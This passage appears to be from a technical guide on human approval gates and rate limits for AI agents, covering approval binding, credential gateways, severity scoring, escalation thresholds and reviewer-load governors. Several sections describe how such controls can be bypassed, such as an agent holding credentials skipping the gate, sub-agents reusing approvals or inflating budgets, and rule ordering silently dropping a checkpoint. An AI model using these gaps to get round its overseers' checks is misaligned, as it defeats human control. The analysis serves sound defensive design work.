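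Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion at 10:00, a customer orders a delivery to one of the 40 addresses at 10:10, and the deletion runs at 10:25. The call hasn't changed, so its digest still matches, but the deletion is now a mistake.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice whose supplier goes onto a blocklist after someone has approved the payment. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to both the action and a particular version of the relevant data. If the data changes before the action runs, the approval is no longer valid.

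The designer has to decide which data changes cancel an approval. If every change to a busy shop's database did, no approval would last. If only changes to the 40 address rows did, the gate could miss the new order, because the shop stores orders in a different table.

EffectMatch also checks what the action does. Databases often make further changes automatically, such as creating a notification when an invoice becomes "paid", and the reviewer can't see these in the command. EffectMatch therefore runs the command inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo together. It then compares the changes with those the approval allows. If they match, it makes them permanent. Otherwise, it undoes them all. At the shop, this would catch a deletion that removed a forty-first row.

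Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 206 public business tasks. It completed every correct run and prevented every incorrect change they tested. In another test, on twelve tasks, they worked out the acceptable result independently before each run, and EffectMatch rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

Someone has to specify the acceptable changes in advance, which is easier for an invoice than for an open-ended coding job. The method also depends on being able to hold changes back, and a database can't recall a payment that has gone to an outside bank. If the bank's reply gets lost, EffectMatch treats the outcome as unknown and stops any work that depends on it, because sending the payment again could pay the supplier twice.

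### Who holds the password

If the agent has the database password, it can delete the rows without going through the gate. Kodathala and colleagues therefore keep the credentials in the gateway and give the agent only a token for submitting requests. The gateway can also issue a short-lived pass for one specific call, which the database or payment service checks before acting.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* applies the same principle to a robot that accepts commands from only one channel, which runs through the gate. The paper proves that no request can bypass the gate, but the proof assumes that no other channel exists. In the simulation's logs, every request that reached the robot had passed both of the gate's automatic checks. In 1,000 trials, the gate blocked 490 unauthorised actions but let through another 17 that its rules missed.

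An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of its task. If the shop's agent hands the database work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's calls must go through the gate too. An approval for one agent should not work for another.

*Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a pilot that enforces approvals for coding agents. Each approval names the agent, the session and the tool, and has an expiry time. The software refuses any call that doesn't match a valid approval, so a sub-agent can't use one that belongs to the main session. The pilot has no procedure for asking again after a refusal. Its approvals also cover a defined range of calls, so they are looser than approvals tied to exact parameters.

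### Inside the agent's software or outside it

Developers usually write the approval step into the application that runs the agent. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) argues that this works for a single application but causes problems across a company, because each team writes its own version. The thresholds for asking a person then differ, and the records of decisions are kept in many places. Microsoft also complains that the rules for agents are scattered across prompts, application code and other software, and has published an open specification for stating them in one portable file.

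Cheng and Cheng propose a separate approval service that all of a company's agents share. An agent's software sends the service the proposed action, the context and the criteria for approval. The service works out whether a person needs to decide and, if so, finds someone with the right role and contacts them through a channel such as email or Slack. That person can approve, reject or defer.

The agent's software can get the decision in two ways. It can poll the service, which means checking repeatedly for a decision. This works even from a laptop that outside systems can't reach. Or it can give the service an address to send the decision to, which avoids repeated checks but only works if the service can reach that address.

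A shared service makes the rules consistent, but in this design it doesn't hold the action. The agent's software has to call the service, wait for the answer and follow it. If a developer forgets to add that call before a deletion, the deletion runs unchecked. A gateway that carries out the action itself avoids this problem.

| | Where the approval rules are | What carries out the call | If a developer forgets the approval step |
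|---|---|---|---|
| Approval inside the application | In each application | The agent's software | The action runs |
| Shared approval service | In one place | The agent's software | The action runs |
| Gateway that holds the credentials | In one place | The gateway | The agent still can't act without the gateway |

The gateway takes more work to set up, because it needs a description of every tool's parameters. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway requires approval for every call to a tool without such a description, so an incomplete set-up gives the reviewer more calls to decide on.

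Cheng and Cheng report no evaluation of their service, so the only argument for it is its design. There is a little evidence on a related choice, where the reviewer answers. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues with simulated reviewers, approval on a separate phone did no measurably better than a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. If a company has limited time, moving the credentials out of the agent's reach is probably a better use of that time than giving reviewers a second device.

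### What commercial products do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen pause for a person's approval while running. These fifteen differ in which actions they hold, how much a single answer covers and how the reviewer can respond.

| Design choice | Variant | Examples from the survey |
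|---|---|---|
| What the product holds | A single command or call | Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT Actions |
| | A change to a file, shown as a comparison | Claude Code, Devin |
| | A plan | Devin |
| | A request for wider access | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| How much one answer covers | One command | Cursor, Windsurf |
| | One use of a tool | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions |
| | One stage of the work | Devin |
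| | The rest of the session | Copilot CLI |
| How the reviewer can respond | Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions |
| | Allow or deny, and remember the answer | Claude Code, Copilot CLI |
| | Approve, edit or reject | LangChain |
| | Approve with comments | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework |

Most of the fifteen hold single commands or calls. This shows the reviewer the exact action but produces the most requests. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. This interrupts the reviewer far less often, but a plan doesn't show the exact commands.

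The option to edit is useful when an action is nearly right. A reviewer who notices that the deletion matches on surname alone could add the postcode to the condition instead of refusing the call and waiting for the agent to try again. The approval then has to apply to the edited call, or the agent's original version might run.

The most common set of responses adds an option to save the answer, such as an "always allow" button. This is much looser than the limited standing approvals described above because it covers future calls whose parameters nobody has seen. Wang and colleagues warn that each click permanently widens what the agent may do. They count only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with any support for narrowing those permissions again, though they note that Claude Code users can edit their settings.

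The survey relies on public documents, so it may miss features that companies haven't described. One researcher classified most of the material, and a second made spot checks. The survey records which mechanisms the products offer but doesn't measure how well people use them.

### A simulated robot with and without the gate

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested what happens when the human approval gate is missing. In a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base, the agent requested medium- and high-risk actions, some with approval and some without, in a space shared with people. The system blocked every unapproved high-risk request when the gate was in place and carried out all of them when it was not.

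The program in this experiment generated the approvals at random, so no person approved or refused anything. The gate's score of 100 per cent shows that it enforces whatever answer it receives, but does not measure the quality of human judgement. The outcome without the gate was equally predictable, because no other part of the system checked for approval.

Another test in the same paper better shows how much the human gate adds to automatic rules. The full system stopped 97.2 per cent of unauthorised actions of all kinds. When the researchers removed only the human gate, the figure fell to 79.3 per cent. The automatic rules could not stop actions that were unauthorised only because nobody had approved them.

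## Choosing which actions a person sees

In the sequence for the shop's deletion, the gate checks the call against its rules, and the result is allow, refuse or ask. That check determines what a reviewer sees.

### What makes an action severe

A severity weight is a number for how severe an action is. Designers usually base it on whether the action is reversible, how much it changes, whom it affects and how sensitive the data is. Many also include novelty, which is how far the action departs from the agent's normal behavior. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts an unusual sequence of tools, volume, destination or set of parameters as a risk in itself.

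Unlike the other items on that list, novelty strictly belongs in the estimate of how likely an error is, although many schemes mix likelihood with harm. An agent's first email to a new supplier is more likely to be a mistake than its hundredth, but it is no more harmful.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) sorts actions into seven levels. The scale was built to grade what agents did in security tests, but a gate could apply most of it before an action runs. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means a control blocked the attempt. The shop examples for the other levels are invented.

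| Level | What the action does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Affects only the current user and is reversible | Creates a draft email |
| L3 | Affects only the current user and is irreversible | Deletes the developer's notes, with no earlier version saved |
| L4 | Reaches another person, an outside address or shared data | Emails a customer |
| L5 | Gives someone lasting access or new powers | Shares the customer folder with a contractor |
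| L6 | Forms a chain of harmful actions that grow more severe | Emails a customer list to the wrong firm, then gives that firm access to the folder |

A program assigns the levels from a table of 24 office tools. Ten of the tools change something, and the other 14 only read, so those 14 always score L0. Deleting a file counts as irreversible because the cloud drive in the tests has no restore function. The same deletion would be reversible on a drive that keeps old versions, and Owiredu-Ashley says the table must be redone for each environment.

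The scale is easy to apply but leaves out size and sensitivity. Deleting one file and deleting ten thousand are both L3, and sharing a lunch menu (L5) ranks higher than either. Reading the shop's whole customer database would score zero. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) handles size better because it rates each tool call together with its parameters, so a narrow search and a bulk export can get different ratings even if they use the same tool.

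Levels like these only rank actions, so a designer who wants to add severities up needs numbers. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, sort the tools of a bank's agents into four classes with weights of 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 5. Simply adding the weights would make ten tools from the lightest class count as much as one from the heaviest, so an agent with many harmless tools would look as dangerous as one that can do real damage. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore cap the total, and prove that in their scheme an agent can't reach a higher risk tier merely by having more tools.

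Their score describes a whole agent, but the way factors are combined matters just as much for a single action. If a designer averages five factors, an irreversible deletion of familiar, internal, non-sensitive data gets a moderate score. Using the highest factor instead avoids this but sends the reviewer more requests.

### Forbid, allow, ask

Most gates apply fixed rules before using any score. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the usual order. Rules that forbid actions come first and have absolute priority, followed by rules that allow routine requests without review. Any other action goes to a person, so actions that nobody foresaw are held by default.

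Some products also have explicit "ask" rules, and it matters when these are checked. Suppose a developer allows all commands to Git, the standard version control program, but wants to be asked about `git push`, which uploads changes. Anthropic documents the order in Claude Code as deny, ask, allow, so the agent has to ask. Docker, which makes software for running applications, uses the order deny, allow, ask for its agents, so the broad permission matches first and the upload goes ahead unless another setting stops it. A developer who copied the two rules from Claude Code to Docker's product would lose the checkpoint without warning.

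In Claude Code, a narrow rule doesn't override a broad one. If a company forbids every command to its cloud provider, a developer can't allow just the command that lists files. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from weakening a prohibition by adding a permission.

Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and impact. They say that broad classes stop harmless actions along with harmful ones, while narrow classes need constant maintenance. Some products avoid part of this work by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox. According to Wang and colleagues, Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code with its sandbox on interrupt the user only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. Cursor instead estimates the risk of each action and asks the user when it exceeds a threshold.

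*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a risk score must not replace fixed prohibitions. If a company forbids sending personal data outside the company without approval, a low score shouldn't let an agent skip that approval. For actions the rules permit, the score can be used to decide whether to ask for an extra approval or just keep a fuller log.

### A short time to cancel

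Between running an action automatically and holding it for approval there is a middle course. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, proposes three tiers:

- **Automatic approval** for low-risk actions, which run at once.
- **Notice with a cancellation window**, in which the software announces the action and runs it after, say, 30 seconds unless the person cancels.
- **Blocking approval** for high-risk actions, which wait until the person decides.

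The middle tier lets unanswered requests go ahead, reversing the safe default of refusing them, so reviewers must respond quickly to stop an action. A reviewer who is halfway through a two-minute request may not see the notice until the window has closed, in which case the action goes ahead just as it would under automatic approval.

Notices therefore suit actions that someone can still undo after the window closes, such as editing a shared document, because a missed notice then does little harm. The shop's email to customers can't be undone, so the company would be relying on someone watching the screen during the half-minute window.

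### The GAIE classification model

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives a complete set of rules for sorting work by severity. The framework, GAIE for short, is for banks and other regulated businesses that use agents to write software. Its Oversight Classification Model sorts whole coding tasks rather than single tool calls, using four inputs:

- **Regulatory impact**: strategic or not. Strategic functions are those for which a regulator requires human oversight, such as credit approval.
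- **Customer proximity**: direct, indirect or internal.
- **Reversibility**: irreversible, partial or full.
- **Data sensitivity**: personal, business or public.

The model is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same tier. The first rule that fits decides:

```
strategic function                                        -> Tier 1
affects customers directly                                -> Tier 2
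affects customers indirectly, and data is personal        -> Tier 2
affects customers indirectly, and change is irreversible  -> Tier 2
confidence in the four inputs is below a threshold        -> Tier 1
code is one step away from a strategic function           -> Tier 1
code is connected to a strategic function at a distance   -> Tier 2
anything else                                             -> Tier 3
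```

In Tier 1, a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code and approves the release afterwards. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves the release. In Tier 3, the code goes live automatically and software monitors it. Kang's examples include changing the credit approval threshold (Tier 1), updating the money transfer screen in a mobile app (Tier 2) and adding a field to an internal log (Tier 3).

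Making an input riskier can reduce oversight because of the order in which Kang's rules apply, although Kang claims this never happens. For example, an internal task one step away from the credit approval code belongs in Tier 1. If the same task also affects customers directly, the customer rule applies first and moves it to Tier 2, which has less oversight.

Kang also intends doubtful classifications to go to Tier 1, but a doubtful task that affects customers directly stays in Tier 2 because it never reaches the confidence rule. A script that permanently deletes old staff records is internal and irreversible and handles personal data, but no rule catches it unless it is connected to a strategic function, so it goes to Tier 3 and runs without human approval.

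Applying every rule and keeping the strictest result would fix the first two faults, but the third needs a new rule. To Kang's credit, anyone can find such faults by reading eight lines, which nobody could do with a language model's risk scores.

No company has tested the model in use. Kang compared it with the Bank of Thailand's policy on AI risk and estimated how much speed it would cost. The central estimate puts 70 per cent of tasks in Tier 3, 20 per cent in Tier 2 and 10 per cent in Tier 1, running at 98, 85 and 55 per cent of the speed without any oversight:

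0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 85 + 0.10 × 55 ≈ 91 per cent

All six inputs are assumptions. How often the model picks the wrong tier remains unknown.

### An escalation threshold from costs

Rules like Kang's leave open how likely harm must be before a person should look. Turan makes this calculable by putting a cost on each outcome, measured in needless interruptions:

| What the action really is | Cost if allowed automatically | Cost if escalated |
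|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Turan uses the matrix to score a gate, but it also implies a threshold for each kind of action. Suppose an action is catastrophic with probability *p* and otherwise safe. Allowing it costs 50*p* on average. Escalating it costs 1 either way. The gate should therefore escalate when

50*p* > 1, or *p* > 2 per cent

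For an action that needs approval with probability *p* and is otherwise safe, allowing costs 5*p*. Escalating costs nothing if approval was needed and 1 if it wasn't, which averages 1 − *p*. The gate should escalate when

5*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/6, about 17 per cent

An action can also carry both risks. If it should be blocked with probability *b* and needs approval with probability *a*, then by the same comparison a person should see it when 50*b* + 6*a* > 1. An action with *b* at 1 per cent and *a* at 10 per cent is below both separate thresholds, but the sum is 1.1, so a person should see it.

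The matrix is based on a reviewer who catches every catastrophic action. If the reviewer catches only a share *d* of them, a review prevents less harm, so the threshold rises to 2 per cent divided by *d*, or 4 per cent at *d* = 0.5. The fatigue in Turan's simulation lowers *d* and therefore raises the threshold for escalating an action.

The thresholds also rise when the reviewer is short of time, because every request takes attention from another. Let *k* be the extra cost of using up one review. Escalation is then worthwhile above (1 + *k*)/50 for a possible catastrophe and above (1 + *k*)/6 for an action that may need approval:

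| Extra cost of a review (*k*) | Escalate a possible catastrophe above | Escalate a possible need for approval above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 17% |
| 1 | 4% | 33% |
| 2 | 6% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 83% |

At *k* = 5, the gate stops escalating actions whose worst outcome is a missing approval. A company can set *k* by how many requests its reviewer can handle. If 100 requests an hour pass the threshold and the reviewer can handle 30, the company can raise *k* until only 30 pass. If the reviews all take the same time, these are the 30 where a review prevents the most expected harm.

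The weak point is the assumption that a catastrophe is only as bad as 50 needless interruptions. At two minutes per review, 50 interruptions take 100 minutes, and losing a production database surely does more harm than that. If a catastrophe is as bad as 5,000 interruptions, the risk threshold for review falls to 0.02 per cent, and it's doubtful that any rule or model can distinguish a risk of 0.01 per cent from one of 0.03 per cent. For the worst actions, a fixed rule that always requires review is more dependable than an estimate of the risk.

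### Scores and labels for 125 actions

Turan's rules and language model (Claude Haiku) scored the 125 actions for risk, and the results give some idea of how well software can apply such thresholds. To catch all 83 dangerous actions, the gate had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too, a false-alarm rate of about 100 per cent. Raising the threshold to a score of 35 cut that rate to 26 per cent, but the gate then missed some dangerous actions.

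These scores are not probabilities of catastrophe, so a company would first have to check how often actions with each score turn out to be harmful.

The scores also separated safe from dangerous actions fairly well overall, better than the result suggests. Turan measures the share of dangerous actions among those the gate allows, averaged over every share of actions it might allow, and gets 0.37. Since two thirds of the set is dangerous, random scores would give about 0.66, and a perfect ranking would give about 0.30. But at least one dangerous action scored about as low as the safest ones, and the threshold needed for zero misses depends entirely on the lowest-scoring dangerous action.

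With Turan's penalties, the policy with the lowest total penalty for this scorer was to escalate almost everything, largely because the set contains only 42 safe actions. Escalating all of them adds a penalty of 42, less than the 50 for missing a single catastrophe. If an agent proposed 990 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones, escalating all the safe ones would add 990, as much as missing about 20 catastrophes. The best policy for ordinary work could therefore be quite different.

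Turan also tested whether the labels themselves are reliable. A language model labelled all 125 actions three times, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. Turan compared the answers with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement between pairs of reviewers, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if each answer were drawn at random from the overall mix of labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Turan found a kappa of 0.52, which researchers conventionally call moderate. If chance alone gave 40 per cent agreement, for example, this kappa would mean that pairs of reviewers agreed on about 71 per cent of comparisons.

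The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47) and called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious reviewer called 45 safe. So for at least 42 actions, about a third, the pragmatic reviewer saw no need for a check and the cautious one did.

No human raters took part. A model told to be cautious will label fewer actions safe than one told to be pragmatic, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. One person, Turan, wrote the reference labels, and the majority of the three simulated reviewers matched them 74 per cent of the time. Turan also deliberately chose hard cases: 54 were ambiguous, 23 disguised their effect or were otherwise adversarial, and 16 looked alarming, though most of these were harmless. Real colleagues judging an agent's everyday work might agree far more often.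 Still, a company that sets one threshold for everybody should know whose tolerance for risk it reflects.

### Harmless steps that add up

All the schemes so far assess one action or task at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination. For example, an agent might read customer records to understand a fault, save a few as test data and then upload its work to a public repository. Each step is ordinary on its own, but together they publish customers' addresses.

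One response is to score the whole sequence. *POLAR* (2026) gives each step a reversibility score between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest as the score of the sequence, so a single irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0. This method can't detect harm that builds up across steps, because a hundred small, reversible price cuts score no worse than one.

Owiredu-Ashley's L6 addresses chains directly, but the results suggest that models have trouble recognising them. Three language models graded 188 recorded episodes and agreed closely with the program's levels overall, but all three rated every L6 chain L4, as though its worst step stood alone. The set contained only three such chains, too few to establish an error rate. The program recognised them because it compares the steps by rule, but it would not count two equally severe leaks as a chain, because L6 requires the severity to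 rise.

A reviewer who sees each request separately faces the same difficulty. Showing the earlier steps beside the current one would help, as would limiting the sum of the severity weights over a period.

### Commands with hidden effects

A severity weight is only as accurate as the gate's information about what the action will do. For example, many web projects run their tests with the command `npm test`, which starts whatever script the project's settings specify. An identical command may check some arithmetic in one project and empty a test database before the tests begin in another.

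Claude Code's rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic warns that they are not a security boundary around the program a command starts. Git, for instance, can run scripts stored in the folder where someone uses it. Claude Code therefore asks before running a command that moves to a different folder and then uses Git, even if both parts are normally read-only. It also asks when it can't fully analyse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

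Sending uncertain actions to a reviewer is sensible, but it doesn't give the reviewer the missing information. Someone who sees `npm test` but not the script it runs has no better basis for a decision than the gate had. For database changes, EffectMatch provides a stronger check by comparing the actual effects before making them permanent, but many other commands can't be previewed this way.

### Weights set by people who want fewer prompts

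The people who decide which actions need approval are often the same people who are interrupted by the prompts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says that requests to approve harmless actions push users towards more permissive settings, though it labels this a belief based on a single observation.

*Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post about Claude Code, recommends approving reads in advance but not writes. Yet the author's settings approve every shell command in advance, including those that deploy software. The author relies on an instruction to Claude Code not to deploy unless asked, rather than on a gate.

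Software can drift the same way without anyone editing a rule. Roitman suggests that software learn its thresholds from what users always approve. This would reduce pointless prompts, but the approvals may be careless. A system that learned from the prescribers who overrode nearly every drug-allergy alert would stop showing the alerts, even for life-threatening reactions.

Kang's conditions for relaxing oversight are stricter. A type of task can move to a lighter tier only after at least 20 consecutive releases without a problem, with reviewers rejecting fewer than 5 per cent and the compliance department agreeing. But even if 14 per cent of releases cause problems, a run of 20 clean ones happens about one time in twenty, assuming releases are independent. Ruling out a 2 per cent problem rate with the same confidence takes about 149 consecutive clean releases. A low rejection rate may also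 mean only that reviewers have stopped reading.

A company can instead set a minimum level of confirmation that users can't lower. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, the agent must ask before submitting a workflow even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. But the system also has a fully automatic mode. Companies that use Claude Code can centrally disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

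Narayanan and Nagaraj have the head of the business line score how much harm an agent could do, and they require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the score. The business line benefits from a low score because its agents then face fewer checks, so the second signature is useful only if the risk officer is free to refuse to sign.

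## Limiting how much may pass

The rules in the previous section apply to one action or task at a time. A rate ceiling is a hard limit on how many actions, or how much total severity, may pass in a given time. It can stop a hundred small price cuts that would each pass on their own, and it works without anyone judging whether an action is right.

### From counting actions to counting severity

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of calls. A company might let each agent make 100 tool calls an hour and hold any further calls until the next hour. This stops an agent stuck in a loop, but it treats all calls alike, so an agent can run 100 deletions in an hour but can't read more than 100 files. If the count resets on the hour, an agent can also make 200 calls in two minutes, 100 at 9:59 and 100 at 10:00.

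Network engineers use a method called the token bucket to control traffic, and it can also carry severity weights. The bucket holds at most *B* points and refills at *r* points an hour. An action with weight *w* runs only if the bucket contains at least *w* points, and running it removes them. (The points are the "tokens". They have nothing to do with the pieces of text that language models process, which also go by that name.) If the bucket contains *b* points now and nothing spends any, then *t* hours later it contains

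min(*B*, *b* + *rt*)

An action that can't pay waits until the refill covers the difference, which takes (*w* − *b*)/*r* hours.

Suppose the online shop's bucket holds 100 points, starts full and refills at 100 points an hour, or 10 every six minutes. Reading source code uses no points, editing a file uses 1, emailing a customer uses 10 and deleting production records uses 50.

| Time | What the agent does | Points available | Cost | Points left |
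|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Reads 200 source files | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 9:00 | Edits 20 files | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 9:06 | Emails three customers | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 9:12 | Deletes a set of rows | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| 9:15 | Requests a second deletion | 25 | 50 | Has to wait |
| 9:30 | Runs the second deletion | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The second deletion goes ahead at 9:30 even if it is a mistake. The ceiling only delays it by 15 minutes, during which somebody might notice that the first deletion went wrong. A ceiling therefore limits how fast damage builds up, but it doesn't replace approval.

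The designer must decide what happens to small actions during the wait. If the agent can keep editing files, 100 edits an hour would use up the whole refill and the deletion would never run. If everything queues behind the deletion, harmless edits stop for a quarter of an hour. Setting points aside for the waiting action is a reasonable compromise.

The bucket doesn't limit actions with a weight of zero, so the gate also needs a plain cap on their number in case an agent gets stuck in a loop. An action that weighs more than the bucket can hold will never run, and the gate should refuse it or send it to a person instead of leaving it waiting. Repairs need an exception, because if restoring deleted rows takes 50 points like any other large change, an agent that has just emptied the bucket can't undo its mistake for half an hour.

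A full bucket permits a burst. In any period of *T* hours, the total severity that passes can reach

*B* + *rT*

With the shop's numbers, that is 200 points in the first hour, twice the hourly refill. The agent could run two deletions in the same second, a third after 30 minutes and a fourth after an hour. A bucket of 50 points with the same refill would allow one deletion at a time and three in the first hour. The long-run rate would still be two deletions an hour, but the agent could send five emails at once instead of ten.

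### Agents that share a target

If the company gives each of 50 agents its own full bucket, together they can run 100 deletions on the same database at once without any agent exceeding its limit. The database therefore needs its own bucket too. Each deletion then draws from both the agent's bucket and the database's, so the 50 agents together can run only two deletions before they have to wait.

Roitman recommends a shared bucket to limit how much text a group of agents may process each minute when they all use the same account with a model provider. When the queue is full, the system immediately refuses new tasks instead of letting the queue grow. The shared bucket and the immediate refusal can also be used to limit severity.

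An agent can also multiply its budget by starting sub-agents. If an agent with 100 points starts nine sub-agents and each gets a fresh 100, the group has 1,000. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, a sub-agent's allowance comes out of its parent's, so the two can't spend the same points. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative allowance. The developers have since fixed this.

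*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under fixed permissions, instead counts what each agent uses against its own budget and the budget of every agent above it in the chain. Before an action starts, the system reserves the most that action could use, and it settles the actual amount afterwards. If it can't tell what happened, it charges the maximum. Without the reservation, two agents could both check a balance of 50 points, each start a 50-point deletion, and together spend 100.

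If two employees each start an agent on the same database, the agents have no common parent, so the database's own budget helps but neither scheme does.

Budgets can also cover what an agent is able to do, as well as what it has done. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent start with few permissions and pay for any others, minute by minute, from a budget that refills. They suggest a weight of 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer. A multiplier then raises the price as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

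*s* = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has. One such combination is access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two. Adding the third would make the multiplier infinite, so the system refuses it.

Access counts until the agent's session ends, even if the agent gives it up sooner, because the data may still be in its prompt. This rule covers the earlier example of an agent that reads customer records and then uploads its work to a public repository. If that agent has also read untrusted content, it can't get permission for the upload, even if each step looks harmless.

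Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 proposal for US intelligence agencies to price access to secret documents in risk tokens. Designers of a later scheme for office staff worried that people would use up their remaining budget at the end of each period to avoid losing it. A budget that refills continuously has no end-of-period deadline. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well their design would work in practice.

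### Limits that follow the reviewer's load

A ceiling that suits a fresh reviewer at nine in the morning may be too high by late afternoon. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, propose reviewer capacity thresholds. An organisation sets the largest load a reviewer can sustain, separately for each level of risk and each period, and then tracks six signals:

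- **Queue age**: how long requests have been waiting.
- **Approvals per hour.**
- **Dwell time**: how long the reviewer spends on each request.
- **Escalation rate.**
- **Override rate**: how often the reviewer overrules what the system proposes.
- **Seeded-error detection rate**: the share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer catches.

These signals are most useful together. A shrinking queue can mean the reviewer is keeping up, but if dwell time is shrinking too, the reviewer may have stopped reading. Only the planted errors directly measure how well the reviewer is doing. Naito suggests using such data to choose the threshold, by plotting errors against workload for each type of task and keeping the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise.

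When the load exceeds the threshold, Reid and colleagues require the system to add delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The earlier example gives an idea of how much of each measure would be needed. Its 50 agents together send 100 requests an hour when none is waiting, and its one reviewer clears 30.

| Response | What it takes in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add delay | Slow each agent from one request every 30 minutes to one every 100 | Every task takes longer |
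| Pause agents | Stop 35 of the 50 | Low-priority work waits |
| Add reviewers | Hire four more, if each reviews for 45 minutes of the hour | Salaries and training |

Pausing 35 agents reduces output less than it seems, because about that many were already idle at any moment. Pausing also lets the company choose which 15 keep working. The company should pause a few more, since delays rise steeply as the reviewer nears full capacity. With 12 agents running, the reviewer would get 24 requests an hour and have some time to spare.

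Software can add delay or pause agents within seconds, but adding staff takes longer, so the system has to rely on these automatic responses until more people arrive. Reid and colleagues also recommend fixed caps on the number of sub-agents running at once, their rate of calls and their use of computing resources. These caps limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after somebody has stopped the agent in charge of them.

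A limit can also apply to the reviewer. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a gate that checks for signs of approval fatigue. In a hypothetical example, an agent sends 47 purchasing requests in 90 minutes. After the 40th approval, the gate detects that the approver's decision time has fallen from 45 seconds to under 3. It blocks further approvals and enforces a 30-minute rest.

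At that pace, about 16 more requests would arrive during the rest, so the approver would return to a longer queue unless the agent also paused. Some careless approvals would have gone through before the gate reacted, and the company would need to recheck them. Sato's example includes no evidence that half an hour is long enough to restore attention.

### A governor that tightens quickly and relaxes slowly

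A governor tightens or relaxes the limits on an agent according to measured load, errors or severity. Reviewer capacity thresholds respond to load. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, describes a governor that responds to errors by adjusting an "assurance requirement", the amount of checking an action needs before it may run. The requirement ranges from letting the action run freely, through having a person confirm a draft, to blocking the action until a person authorises it.

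The governor relies on checks of the agent's finished work. Its control signal is the pass rate, the share of recent checks that the work passed. The control law has two thresholds, with a gap between them:

```
after each evaluation of a class of actions:
    if the pass rate is below the lower threshold:
        raise the requirement by one level at once
    else if the pass rate has stayed above the upper threshold
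            for N evaluations in a row:
        lower the requirement by one level
    else:
        leave the requirement as it is
```

The gap keeps the requirement from repeatedly rising and falling when the pass rate stays near a single value. The rule is deliberately lopsided because missing a dangerous action usually does much more harm than some extra checking.

One passage in Zagarella requires a rise after any single failure, while another requires it only when the pass rate drops below the lower threshold. If the governor measures the pass rate over the last 20 checks and the lower threshold is 90 per cent, one failure leaves the rate at 95 per cent, so only the first rule tightens the limits.

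The choice matters if the checks make mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly fails good work one time in 20, every failure raises the requirement, and lowering it takes 20 passes in a row. On average, a failure then comes every 20 checks, but a run of 20 passes takes about 36. The requirement would rise to the strictest level and stay there most of the time, even though the agent had done nothing wrong. Zagarella warns that a long waiting period makes recovery from a false failure disproportionately slow, but leaves whoever deploys the governor to choose the numbers.

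Tightening the requirement also creates work for the reviewer. If a class of actions runs 60 times an hour and one failure makes every action in it need a person's confirmation, a reviewer who clears 30 requests an hour receives 60 more an hour. The governor would add this load just when the agent has become less reliable. Lowering the rate ceiling for that class at the same time would avoid this.

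Neither Sato's mechanism nor Zagarella's governor is a standard. Both appear in Internet-Drafts, working documents that people submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Zagarella's document is an individual draft in its second version, dated 24 August 2026, and it isn't in any of the streams that lead to publication. It expires on 25 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The draft's control law is only a reference design that implementers may ignore, and Zagarella reports no tests.

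### The case for capping AI output

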